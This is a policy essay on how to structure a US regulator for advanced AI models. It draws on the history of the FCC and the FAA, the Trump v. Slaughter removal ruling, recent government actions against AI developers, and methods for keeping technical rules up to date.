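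Publishing regulators' contacts with industry costs less and is less likely to put off recruits. The FCC tightened its rules on private contacts after a scandal in the late 1950s, in which applicants for television licences had approached commissioners privately and some commissioners had accepted favours. According to *Regulating the Regulators*, two commissioners and a White House aide lost their jobs because of the investigation. For most pending rules, a company that meets FCC officials must now file a summary of the meeting, usually within two business days, so that opponents can respond.

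Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency alone would restrain industry. A summary can be vague, and a log of meetings is of little use if nobody has time to read it. Still, such records would supply the evidence of intent and action that most claims of capture lack. An AI regulator could keep dangerous details secret and publish who attended each meeting, which rule or model they discussed and what the company asked for.

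A funded public advocate would have the time to read those records. Many American states have an office that represents household customers when a power company asks to raise its prices. An AI advocate would be especially useful in court. A developer has reason to appeal when the regulator blocks its model, but when the regulator approves a dangerous model, usually nobody with the right to sue has seen the evidence. Congress could give the advocate access to confidential files and the right to challenge approvals, though it would have to draft that right carefully for the courts to accept it.

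The statute would need to define the advocate's purpose just as carefully. Moss and Carpenter report that consumer advocacy programmes work best when the representatives have expertise, public legitimacy and a common purpose. People who use AI want cheap and capable products as well as safe ones, so an advocate for "the public" could have to represent conflicting interests. The statute should direct the office to represent people whom a catastrophic failure would harm, and leave the case for faster release to the companies, since they will argue for it anyway.

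Rival experts may help a regulator most, because much of the companies' influence comes from knowing more than anyone else. The National Academy panel helped the FCC separate AT&T's real technical concerns from its commercial ones. Competing companies can provide some of the same help. If the regulator gave Alder an easier test than other developers, they would have the skill to notice and a reason to complain, but they would have no such reason if the test were too easy for all of them.

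The regulator needs experts who do not depend on any developer. University researchers are the obvious source, but many rely on AI companies for money, computing or access to models. The regulator could use its levy to fund independent research and give outside researchers secure access to the models it reviews. It could also assign a few of its own staff to argue against each important approval, an idea that Moss and Carpenter take from the legal scholar James Kwak. Those employees should publish their objections when they are overruled, since an agency can otherwise appoint critics and ignore them.

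## Who can remove the leaders and direct their decisions

A president who can dismiss a regulator's leaders has more influence over them than most companies do. Congress has traditionally used four devices to limit that influence. It gives an agency several commissioners, so a president has to win over a majority. It staggers their terms so that their seats don't all fall vacant together. It caps how many can come from one party. Often it also adds for-cause protection, which lets the president dismiss an official only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty.

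The FCC has several commissioners, staggered terms and party balance, but its statute has never contained a for-cause clause, perhaps because of when it was written. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the Senate's consent before a president could fire a postmaster, and its reasoning cast doubt on any limit on the president's power to fire officials. Congress passed the Communications Act in 1934, a year before the Court approved for-cause protection for another commission. Some lawyers argued that the FCC's fixed terms and party balance implied the same protection. Broadband Breakfast's *Is the FCC an Independent Agency?* (2025) reports that Harold Feld of the advocacy group Public Knowledge based this argument on a 1958 ruling about a commission that settled war claims.

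The FAA's single administrator has a five-year term, but the president can end it at any time. Mike Whitaker took over in October 2023 and left 15 months later, on the day of Trump's second inauguration. Elon Musk, a leading Trump supporter, had called for Whitaker to resign after the FAA proposed fining Musk's company SpaceX, but nobody has shown that this was why Whitaker left.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

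The FTC had all four protections. In March 2025 Trump fired its two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and a district judge ruled for her, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case in which the Supreme Court upheld the same clause after Franklin Roosevelt fired an FTC commissioner.

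On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion begins with the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to one president. Roberts reasoned that the president cannot carry out the laws alone, so other officials use that power for him, and he can answer for what they do only if he can remove them. Roberts found the same view in *Myers* and in the debates of the first Congress in 1789. He held that the FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court.

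The 1935 Court had avoided this result by describing the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts overruled whatever was left of that decision. Some questions remain open, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains:

- The Federal Reserve keeps its protection. In *Trump v. Cook*, a ruling of the same day, the Court upheld it because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which goes back to the national banks of 1791 and 1816.
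- The Court did not decide whether Congress may protect judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court.
- A body that uses no executive power, for example one that only investigates and reports to Congress, may still have protected leaders.
- The majority did not explicitly address lower-ranking officers or career civil servants.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, pointed out that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had relied on the 1935 decision. She added that a president who can fire commissioners at will can also undo fixed terms and party balance. The FTC was down to two members. She also asked why the Constitution would allow independence only for agencies that influence monetary policy, and predicted "chaos" over where the new rule ends.

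Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but shared some of the dissenters' concern. Congress may have given commissions such wide powers only because it believed presidents would not control them. It granted those powers by a simple majority but would probably need two thirds of each chamber to override a president's veto and take them back.

### What the ruling means for an AI commission

An AI commission that could refuse licences, write binding rules and fine companies would almost certainly be using executive power as Roberts defined it. Congress could still give it five members with staggered terms, but a new president could fire any of them on his first day and leave the other party's seats empty. The exception for the Federal Reserve would not protect the commissioners, because no early American institution resembles an AI regulator.

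Adding a for-cause removal clause anyway could leave Congress with a law it never wanted. When the Court has struck down such clauses, it has usually left the agency's powers in place. Suppose legislators agreed to strong licensing powers only because independent commissioners would hold them. One successful lawsuit would then give the president control of those powers. Congress could provide that the licensing powers lapse if the clause is struck down, but then every developer that disliked the regulator would have a reason to challenge the clause.

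The ruling mainly hurts plans for an independent commission like the one Senator Bennet proposed in 2022. It changes less for the AI bills now before Congress because they would put the regulator inside the Commerce Department, and presidents have always been able to dismiss the commerce secretary.

Congress might still be able to protect leaders from removal if they ran a separate body that only tested models and published its findings. Roberts's opinion distinguishes enforcement from work "of an investigative and informative nature". A removable official would then decide whether to block a model, with any unwelcome findings already public. The testing body would need developers' consent or another agency's orders to get access to models, because a power to compel companies would make it more like the FTC.

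Presidents can also direct an agency without firing anyone. In February 2025 Trump ordered the independent commissions to send their significant rules to the White House for review, as ordinary departments had done for decades. A commissioner could vote against a rule the White House wanted, but after *Slaughter* the president could fire the commissioner for that vote.

### Pressure on broadcasters

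At a Senate hearing on 17 December 2025, FCC chairman Brendan Carr said that the agency "is not formally an independent agency" because the president can remove its commissioners (Dillon, 2025, *What does it mean if the FCC isn't independent?*). The FCC deleted "independent" from the mission statement on its website during the hearing, according to the press freedom group CPJ (2025). *Slaughter* later supported Carr's reading of the law. The FCC's recent treatment of broadcasters shows how a chairman with that view can use licences.

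The FCC had spent much of 2025 investigating news organisations that Trump disliked. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2025) lists inquiries into ABC, NBC, NPR and PBS, and a demand that CBS hand over the transcript of an interview. CBS's owner, Paramount, also needed the FCC's approval to transfer station licences in its sale to Skydance Media. In July 2025 Paramount paid $16 million to settle a private lawsuit that Trump had brought over the same interview. Carr met the head of Skydance days later, and the FCC then approved the sale, according to Folkenflik (2025). Washingtonian's *How Brendan Carr Became MAGA's Media Watchdog* (2026) reports that Carr denies any connection and says the FCC "ran a standard review process". The order of events does not prove that he made the settlement a condition of approval, but Paramount had an obvious reason to settle with the president while it needed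 permission from an official who answers to him.

ABC came under more direct pressure. In September 2025 Carr suggested that the FCC might act against the network over remarks by its late-night host Jimmy Kimmel, and ABC took Kimmel off the air for six days. On 27 April 2026 Trump demanded that ABC fire him over a joke about the first lady. The next day an FCC bureau issued a two-page order telling the eight stations that ABC owns to apply for licence renewal within a month (Bloomberg Government, *FCC Plans Early Review of ABC Licenses After Kimmel Flap*, 2026). Their licences had between 2.5 and 5.2 years left to run, according to the complaint that ABC (2026) filed in August. According to Reason's *A Federal Judge Blocks the FCC's Review of ABC's Licenses* (2026), the FCC had not called in licences early for more than half a century.

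The government's order cited possible breaches of the ban on employment discrimination. Carr thought Disney, ABC's owner, might have broken the ban through its diversity programmes. Hearn (2026) reported in *Disney Is Fighting FCC ‘At the Wrong Time in the Wrong Court’* that Carr said the agency had made no decision about renewal. Carr also told senators that the Supreme Court does not regard enforcing the public interest standard as censorship (Michigan Public, 2025). The 1943 *National Broadcasting Co.* decision gives that argument some support, and broadcasters do use valuable frequencies without paying for them at auction.

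But the timing was suspicious, and in July Carr undercut the official explanation. He said the review would also consider ABC's decision not to broadcast a Trump speech live, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FCC Chairman Brendan Carr targets news outlets* (2026). On 25 November, federal district judge Loren AliKhan temporarily blocked the review. She found that ABC would probably prove that the FCC had retaliated against it for protected speech, and called the question "not a close case". The FCC plans to appeal, according to Butts's *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss* (2026).

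The structure of the commission did little to protect ABC. A staff bureau issued the order, so the commissioners did not have to vote on it. The FCC had only three sitting members, two of them Republicans (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). Anna Gomez, the Democrat, could object publicly but could not stop her colleagues. ABC did not lose a licence and may never lose one, because the FCC must normally take public comments and hold a full hearing before it refuses a renewal. Such a hearing can take months or years, according to an FCC document. This delay also lets the FCC keep a broadcaster worried for years without having to win the case.

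Presidents had tried to use broadcasting licences before. In September 1972 Richard Nixon told aides that the *Washington Post*, which was investigating the Watergate break-in, would have trouble renewing the licences of its television stations. Challengers, some with ties to Nixon, soon contested two of the *Post*'s licences in Florida, but the company kept both. The FCC of 1972 had no for-cause clause either, so its commissioners' independence depended on custom. A new AI agency will not have had time to develop such customs, so Congress should not rely on them to protect it.

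### The actions against Anthropic and the request to OpenAI

Even without a licensing law, the Trump administration has put similar pressure on AI companies. On 12 June 2026, it imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's two most advanced models. Such controls normally restrict sales abroad, but a company that cannot tell which of its users are foreign may have to withdraw a product from everyone. Both models became available again on 1 July, according to Conner's account of the licensing system. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual rules on public comment and judicial review, so Anthropic had fewer legal protections than an airline or a broadcaster would have.

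OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request on 26 June and said it had told officials which partners would get access. Sam Altman, the company's head, called the limit "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release. OpenAI had agreed to the delay, which lasted only twelve days.

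Mythos's hacking ability gave the government a serious reason to be cautious. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against the model may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It also says the secrecy would let a president hold back one company's model and allow a competitor's to be released. Without a published standard, nobody outside the administration can compare how it treated the two companies.

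Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. The company had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets it keep a supplier's products out of military systems. The military understandably objects to a supplier that wants a say in how it fights. It also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was itself a security risk.

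Courts disagreed about the designations. In August a federal court in California held that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting the argument about Anthropic's influence over its models. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), describes both rulings.

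The Pentagon can choose its own suppliers, and losing a customer is less serious than losing permission to operate. Still, the same administration took both actions against one company within about four months, and no public record shows whether the first influenced the second. A licensing law would give officials a much stronger tool for such disputes unless the law limited their reasons for using it.

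### The cases for and against presidential control

Besides his constitutional argument, Roberts argued that when officials use power badly, voters should know whom to blame and be able to remove that person. He added that commissioners whom the president cannot fire often become more obedient to Congress, which has its own political interests.

This argument is stronger for AI in some respects. Decisions about frontier models can affect national defence, and a commission that nobody could remove might block a model that the armed forces needed. Politicians may also respond faster to public alarm than officials do. In March 2019 the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying for three days after the second crash, while much of the world grounded it, and Trump himself announced the American grounding. It is unclear how far he influenced the decision. Boeing's chief executive had called him the day before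 to vouch for the aircraft, so direct access to a president can help the regulated company too.

Sotomayor argues that some agencies should be insulated from the president because some decisions should not depend on who is "disfavored or owed a favor". Elections are a poor check on a single licensing decision, because voters judge a president's whole record and a second-term president cannot run again. Gorsuch added that controlling many agencies together gives a president more power than controlling each one separately would suggest. A company might survive an FCC investigation, only to face a hostile rule from the FTC and a prosecution based on a third agency's rule. Control over AI licences would give the president another way to put pressure on companies, and for a company like Anthropic it would be the most important one.

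Congress and the president should set the level of risk the country will accept in a statute or a published rule, because accountability to voters matters most for that decision. The regulator's leaders most need insulation from political pressure when they apply that limit to a particular company. Whether a model from Alder, the invented chatbot developer, exceeds the limit is a question of evidence, and winning an election does not make someone better able to judge it.

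### How Britain and the EU arrange it

Other governments do not have to work around the American Constitution, but their regulators are not fully independent either.

| | Who leads it | Who can remove the leaders | Who else can direct its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC | Up to five commissioners | The president, almost certainly for any reason | The White House reviews its significant rules |
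| FAA | One administrator | The president, for any reason | The transportation secretary approves the most important rules |
| Ofcom | A board whose chair and other non-executive members are ministers' choices | Ministers, but for the non-executives only on grounds such as misbehaviour, incapacity or a conflict of interest | Ministers can set broad priorities and order changes to some online safety codes |
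| EU AI Office | A European Commission official | The Commission | The Commission makes the binding decisions, including fines |

Ofcom is a separate corporation that Parliament created in 2002. Its non-executive members have a form of the removal protection that FTC commissioners lost in *Slaughter*, though Parliament could end it with an ordinary law. Ministers can still shape Ofcom through appointments. In 2021 an interview panel judged Paul Dacre, a former newspaper editor and the government's reported favourite for chair, unsuitable. The government restarted the competition so that he could apply again, but he withdrew, and it later appointed Michael Grade, a Conservative member of the House of Lords.

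The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and has no separate legal existence. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, which gives the office some independence from them. But the Commission also promotes European AI companies and negotiates trade with the United States, whose government has repeatedly objected to Europe's digital rules. Commissioners may therefore consider tariffs when deciding whether to fine an American developer. The Commission must still share its preliminary findings with a developer and hear the developer's response before imposing a fine, which the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase.

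### Substitutes for for-cause protection

Under American law, Congress can still control how an agency reaches its decisions. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies. These rules cannot prevent an official from being fired, but they can make an improper order easier to detect and reverse.

Narrow written criteria would probably be the best protection against political pressure. FCC chair Brendan Carr could bring ABC's treatment of a presidential speech into a licence review because almost anything can bear on "the public interest". If officials could block an AI model only for failing published safety limits, they would have to claim that it had failed them, and a judge could ask to see the test results. The FAA's written standards protect manufacturers in this way, even though presidents have always been able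 to fire its administrator.

The agency should also publish its reasons each time it approves, delays or blocks a model, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The law should require the agency to treat models with similar abilities and safeguards equally. With about five leading developers, unequal treatment would be fairly easy to spot. If one developer waited four months while a rival with the same test results waited three weeks, the first developer could ask a court to make the agency explain the difference.

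Anthropic's June framework includes an option that would require the agency to go to court before imposing a penalty, which would add protection where delay is tolerable. At present, a company usually has to sue after the government acts. ABC won its injunction 99 days after filing suit, though its stations stayed on the air during that time. If Alder's models were offline for 99 days, the company would lose about $3.3 billion of its $12 billion in yearly revenue, even if it then won its case.

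Judges are not experts in AI, and some dangers require action before a hearing can be held, especially when a developer is about to publish a model's weights. The agency's head therefore needs an emergency power. Federal courts already issue temporary orders without hearing the other side, and these orders normally expire after 14 days unless the judge extends them. An AI law could likewise let the agency block a model for 14 days, then require a judge's approval to keep blocking it.

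None of this would matter if the government could restrict models through export controls instead. The Center for American Progress proposes mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override for any restriction on a model, whatever legal authority the government uses. Disclosure and court access are essential. A congressional override would be weaker than it sounds, because the Supreme Court has barred Congress since 1983 from cancelling executive decisions without passing a new law, which the president can veto. An expiry date would work better, because the president would need Congress to extend any restriction that would otherwise lapse after, say, 90 days.

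If Congress chose a commission, it could also require a minimum number of members or a supermajority for important decisions, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. If a five-member AI commission, with three members from the president's party, needed four votes to punish a developer, the president's allies could not act alone, and firing the other two members would leave too few votes. But a president who wanted no AI regulation could fire those two members to paralyse the commission. The National Labor Relations Board, which oversees union elections, could not decide cases for most of 2025 because Trump had fired a member and left it short of the required number. A supermajority rule would make it harder for a president to punish companies out of spite, but it would not protect the public if the president neglected regulation. Congress should therefore require a supermajority for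 penalties and let a simple majority or a single official order emergency blocks.

Career staff need protection as well, because a president who cannot change the criteria may try to change the test results. Civil service law generally bars agencies from firing them without cause, but it exempts jobs that involve making policy. Gorsuch notes that a 2026 rule extended that exemption to tens of thousands more positions. An AI statute should state that the people who run and score tests do not make policy. It should also require them to sign their findings, and require the agency's head to publish a written explanation when overruling them. The duty to explain would remain even if the courts extended *Slaughter* to civil servants.

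An automatic levy would remove one more way to punish a regulator for an unwelcome finding. The statute should also require the agency to keep a minimum number of evaluators, because a new head could otherwise collect the levy and hire no one.

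## Keeping rules up to date with the technology

Narrow written criteria restrain officials only while the criteria fit the technology. A hacking test that separates dangerous models from safe ones this year may be useless next year, when every leading model fails it. An American agency normally has to follow a long public procedure to replace a binding rule.

### How an agency makes a rule

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the basic steps for making a rule. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invites comments, often for 60 days. It must consider the comments and answer the important ones before it publishes the final rule, which usually takes effect at least 30 days later. A company that dislikes the rule can ask a court to set it aside, for example because the agency ignored evidence or made a change that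 nobody could have foreseen from the proposal.

Most of the delay comes before and after the comment period. For an important rule, the FAA must also estimate costs and benefits. It then needs approval from the transportation secretary's office and from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews regulations for the White House. Both offices review the rule twice, first as a proposal and then in final form.

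GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking* (2001) covers 76 significant rules that the FAA worked on in fiscal years 1995 to 2000. The FAA finished 29 of them, taking a median of about two and a half years from formal start to publication. Six took ten years or more. The FAA also waited at least five years to begin a quarter of the rules that Congress had ordered and a third of those that the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended.

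In 1998 the FAA tried to speed up rulemaking with a steering committee, a new tracking system and a target of 450 days for drafting a proposal. The share of proposals drafted within that time fell from 47 per cent in the three years before the reform to 19 per cent in the three years after. GAO found that managers had kept several layers of internal review and left some policy disputes unresolved until late in the process.

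The FCC can be faster. It proposed repealing its net neutrality rules in May 2017 and voted to repeal them that December. Opening a large new band of frequencies to Wi-Fi took 18 months, from October 2018 to April 2020. The FCC's commissioners adopt rules by vote, and until 2025 they did not have to send them to the White House first. In the mid-2000s the agency told Congress that it had cut the average time between circulating a draft and adopting it from 15 days to 10, according to TV Tech's *FCC Strives to Shorten Action Turnarounds*, but that covers only the end of the process. GAO's *Telecommunications* (2007) warns that some groups had access to nonpublic information about the FCC's rulemaking, which may have given them an advantage.

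AI companies release new models much faster than either agency makes rules. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and released Mythos 5.2 in November. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely in July and had reached GPT-6.2 by November. The table assumes that a developer releases a major model every six months. The starting points differ, so the comparison is rough.

| Process | Time | New models from one developer |
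|---|---|---|
| FCC's net neutrality repeal, proposal to vote | 7 months | 1 |
| FCC's new Wi-Fi band, proposal to vote | 18 months | 3 |
| FAA's median for significant rules, formal start to publication | 30 months | 5 |
| FAA's rule on drones flying beyond the pilot's sight | More than 5 years, unfinished | At least 10 |

### The delay to mobile telephones

In December 1947 Douglas Ring, an engineer at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, described how to serve many more mobile telephones with the same frequencies. Existing systems covered a whole city from one powerful transmitter, so each channel could carry only one call at a time. Ring proposed dividing the city into small cells with weak transmitters, so that cells some distance apart could use the same channel. Nobody could yet build equipment to pass a call between cells as a car moved.

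The FCC gave most of the suitable frequencies to television. In 1952 it set aside 70 channels in the UHF band for TV stations, and many of those channels stayed empty. AT&T asked for part of the band in 1958, and the FCC decided against the change in 1964. By 1976 AT&T's mobile service in New York had about 545 customers and a waiting list of about 3,700. The FCC had reopened the question by then, but it took another fifteen years to settle it:

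- In 1968 it began a new inquiry into moving some television frequencies to mobile radio.
- In 1970 it tentatively set aside a block for cellular networks run by telephone companies.
- In 1974 it cut that block by almost half, and in 1975 it opened the block to other companies.
- In 1977 it let AT&T build a trial network in Chicago, which began operating the next year.
- In 1981 it decided to issue two licences in each city, one of them for the local telephone company.
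- In 1982 it took applications for the 30 largest cities, and in October 1983 commercial service began in Chicago.

Much of the argument was about AT&T's dominance. Motorola, which sold two-way radios, and many small radio-telephone companies feared that AT&T would monopolise the new service. The delay had some benefit, because the second licence gave customers some competition. But Japan had already opened a cellular network in 1979, and the Nordic countries had followed in 1981.

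Jeffrey Rohlfs, Charles Jackson and Tracey Kelley, of the consultancy NERA, estimated in 1991 that the delay had cost the United States about $86 billion. They assumed that the FCC could have gone straight from its 1970 decision to licensing, with cellular service starting in 1973. In 1997 the economist Jerry Hausman used prices and subscriber numbers from large American cities to estimate how much the service was worth to customers beyond what they paid. His upper figure was about $50 billion a year by 1994, which would make each year of delay very expensive.

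Such estimates depend heavily on how customers respond to price. If the demand curve is a straight line, customers' gain equals their spending divided by twice the price elasticity, which is the percentage fall in use when the price rises by 1 per cent. If customers spend $10 billion, their gain is $10 billion at an elasticity of 0.5 and $20 billion at an elasticity of 0.25.

The starting date matters just as much. Phones in 1973 would have been bulkier and more expensive than those of 1983, and fewer people would have wanted one. The Chicago trial shows that a network was practical by 1978, so the FCC is clearly responsible for about five years of the delay, while its responsibility for the earlier years is open to argument. Even a five-year delay probably cost customers billions of dollars.

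The FCC also lost time choosing who would get the licences. In comparative hearings, applicants argued over which of them would serve the public best. The agency switched to lotteries for smaller markets in 1984 and received nearly 400,000 applications, many from speculators. One group won the licence for Cape Cod and sold it to a telephone company for about $41 million. Congress authorised auctions in 1993. The FCC later reported that getting from application to licence took an average of 720 days with hearings, 412 with lotteries and 233 with auctions. But NextWave went bankrupt after bidding $4.7 billion for licences at auction in 1996, and lawsuits tied up the frequencies for years.

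An AI regulator has no reason to hold auctions, because any number of models can be on sale at once. Selling places in a testing queue would let the richest developers go first. But the regulator can avoid comparative hearings by checking each model against a fixed limit, so no developer has to wait while rivals argue about who deserves approval.

### Drones and the use of waivers

Congress first told the FAA in 2012 to fit drones into the national airspace, according to the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. The agency's 2016 rule let businesses fly small drones, but the pilot or an observer had to keep the aircraft in sight. Most flights beyond visual range need an individual waiver, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. The limit causes few problems for a wedding photographer but makes it hard to inspect 50 miles of power line after a storm.

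The FAA began work on a general rule for longer drone flights more than four years before it proposed one (FLYING, *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*). In 2024 Congress gave it four months to publish a proposal and 16 months from publication to finish the rule. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025, eleven months late, and then missed President Trump's deadline of 1 February 2026 for the final rule. It sent the final rule to OIRA for review on 10 July 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The rule was still there on 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

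DroneXL (2026) attributes the missed February deadline to a dispute over which aircraft has to give way. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would sometimes have to yield to a drone, except near airports, in busy airspace and over the most crowded areas. The FAA reopened public comments on this question in January, and Ryan notes that the GAO later found gaps in the agency's planning to prevent collisions. The FAA had good reason to take more time, because a mistake could kill a pilot. However, the dispute does not explain the thirteen years between Congress's first instruction and the proposal.

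Waivers reduced the harm from this delay. FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) lists them among the agency's milestones because the companies that received them showed how longer flights could work at scale. The agency learned from these operations, and some customers got deliveries years before there was a rule. But each company had to make its own case for a waiver, which favours those with experienced lawyers.

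An AI regulator could grant a waiver when a developer has a new safeguard that works as well as the required one. It should publish each waiver's terms, offer them to any developer that meets the same conditions, and set an end date. If several developers use the same waiver successfully, the regulator should turn it into a rule.

### Net neutrality and old statutes

An agency may also change a rule too often. Net neutrality rules forbid broadband companies from blocking or slowing particular websites, or charging them for faster delivery. Under the Communications Act, the FCC can regulate a "telecommunications service" much as it regulated the old telephone network, but it has far less power over an "information service". Congress wrote these definitions in 1996, when most people reached the internet through a telephone line, and did not say which category broadband belonged to.

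In 2005 the Supreme Court let the FCC treat cable broadband as an information service. The Court applied the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The FCC later used the same freedom to change the classification three times. In 2015 a Democratic majority classified broadband as a telecommunications service and adopted strict net neutrality rules. A Republican majority reversed the decision in 2017, and a Democratic majority restored the rules in April 2024. Each vote was three to two along party lines. An appeals court upheld the 2015 rules and later most of the 2017 repeal.

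The Supreme Court ended that deference in June 2024 in *Loper Bright*. Judges may still give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency has held it consistently, but they do not have to accept it. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit appeals court struck down the restored net neutrality rules, holding that broadband providers offer an information service.

*Loper Bright* makes rules more stable, because a new majority can no longer adopt the opposite reading of the same words. It also makes old statutes harder to apply to new technology. If Congress defined a frontier model only by the computing used in training, a court would probably not let the regulator extend the definition to a dangerous model trained with much less. Officials who lack a suitable law may use an unsuitable one, as the Commerce Department did when it used export controls against Anthropic's models.

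Congress can avoid much of this problem by drafting an AI law carefully. The law should expressly let the regulator revise the computing threshold, add tests and change the list of covered risks, and it should set limits on each power.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes another way to prevent political reversals. The regulator could raise federal standards but never reduce the margin of safety, and it could add categories of risk but not remove them. The FCC's history makes this attractive. But a regulator will make mistakes, and may discover that an expensive safeguard does nothing. ARI would let the regulator relax technical requirements as safety science improves, provided the public faced no more risk. Companies and their critics would disagree about when that condition was met, so the regulator should have to publish the evidence for any relaxation.

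### Rules that need fewer changes

Performance standards, such as the FAA's 90-second evacuation test, state the result a product must achieve and leave the design to the manufacturer. In August 2017 the FAA applied this approach to small aeroplanes. The old rules listed the instruments each aircraft needed, including an oil-pressure gauge for each engine. The new rules require the aircraft to give the crew whatever information they need to fly it, which also works for an electric motor with no oil pressure to measure.

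The FAA still needs detailed methods for checking compliance. For small aeroplanes, committees at ASTM International, a private standards body, write most of these methods, and the FAA decides whether to accept each one. It can accept a new method faster than it can write a rule. Manufacturers strongly influence the committees, so the regulator needs engineers who can spot a weak method.

Congress ordered this reform in 2013 with a deadline of December 2015, and the FAA issued the rules a year late. The rules for engines remain less flexible, although the FAA can write special conditions for an unusual design. AIN's *GAO* (2026) reports that a May 2027 deadline for electric-engine standards is at risk because the Trump administration's drive to cut bureaucracy sidelined the advisory committee that Congress had assigned to the task. Cutting procedure does not always make an agency faster,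 particularly if it also removes the people who know how to draft the rule.

An AI performance standard might limit how much a model improves an untrained person's chance of making a dangerous pathogen. The regulator could keep that limit while updating the trials used to measure the improvement. The FCC does something similar with radio equipment. Its rules contain the emission limits, and its laboratory publishes guidance on measuring emissions and can update that guidance without a full rulemaking.

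The Foundation for American Innovation supports the FRONTIER Act for a related reason. The Act relies on evaluators' judgment of what is adequate and does not write today's tests into statute. But until someone sets a limit for what counts as "adequate", developers could not predict whether they would pass. Brookings' 2023 commentary *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency* proposes jointly drafted codes of conduct for AI, like those in the 2020 plan for a Digital Platform Agency. Joint drafting could work for AI tests, provided independent experts also took part.

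### Thresholds and expiry dates

Computing thresholds go out of date fairly predictably. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of language model performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today could be matched after *t* months with 10²⁶ × 2^(−*t*/8) FLOP. That is about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP after a year and about 7 × 10²⁴ after 30 months, the FAA's median time for a rule. After a little over three years, a developer could match the model with the 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Cedar, the invented 40-person biology company, used for its own. Dangerous abilities may not follow the same trend.

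Anthropic proposes a yearly review of who is covered. It also proposes that developers publish risk reports every six months at first, and more often if progress accelerates. ARI would review the computing threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities. Its plan also exempts any developer that spends less than $100 million a year on training, so lowering the computing threshold alone would never bring Cedar under the rules.

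A regulator could review the threshold without deciding whether to change it. To prevent this, Congress could make the threshold fall by half each year unless the regulator published reasons to keep it unchanged. This would cover more harmless developers over time, so a newly covered company's first duty should be a cheap screening test.

Expiry dates put similar pressure on Congress. ARI would end its whole regime after nine years unless Congress renewed it, with staggered reviews in the later years and a GAO review of each function before the regime expired. The deadline would force legislators to look at a law they might otherwise leave alone for decades, as they did with the Civil Aeronautics Board.

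The communications and aviation agencies have had mixed experience with expiration dates. The FCC's power to hold spectrum auctions lapsed from March 2023 until July 2025 because Congress could not agree on the terms of an extension, even though few people wanted the auctions to end. In 2004 Congress temporarily barred the FAA from writing most rules to protect passengers on commercial spaceflights, so that companies could gain experience. That ban was due to end in 2012, but Congress has extended it repeatedly, most recently to 2028.

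Nine years is also too long to keep AI rules current. Nine years ago, in December 2017, OpenAI had not released its first GPT model. An expiry date that far off would do little to remove outdated tests, and it could eventually let opponents end the regulator's powers just by blocking a vote. Congress should make the basic powers permanent and let individual technical rules expire after two or three years unless the regulator renews them with new evidence.

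### Acting before the permanent rules are ready

Representative Sara Jacobs says the SAFE AI Act is "built to adapt as the technology changes", according to her office. But Hashim and colleagues say the bill's biggest problem is that most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028. Only an emergency power to halt models would apply almost immediately.

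Some of that wait is reasonable, because the government would have to hire evaluators and write standards before it could test every model. But developers could take on some duties much sooner. A federal law could give them a month or two to start providing the safety frameworks and incident reports that California already requires. It could also make each company follow the limits in its own framework until government standards replaced them. The regulator should bring each standard into force as soon as it is ready, and all of them within 18 months.

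The July text of the FRONTIER Act set 180-day deadlines for three sets of rules, according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan (2026). The FAA's experience suggests that an agency may well miss deadlines like these. GAO found that the FAA had missed a statutory limit of 16 months from the end of public comments for more than half of its projects. Congress got better results from the Environmental Protection Agency. In 1984, it ordered the agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste and provided that companies could no longer put that waste in landfills if the agency missed a deadline. The agency largely met the deadlines, partly because industry wanted the rules too. An AI law could similarly make the regulator's latest draft standard apply if the final one was late.

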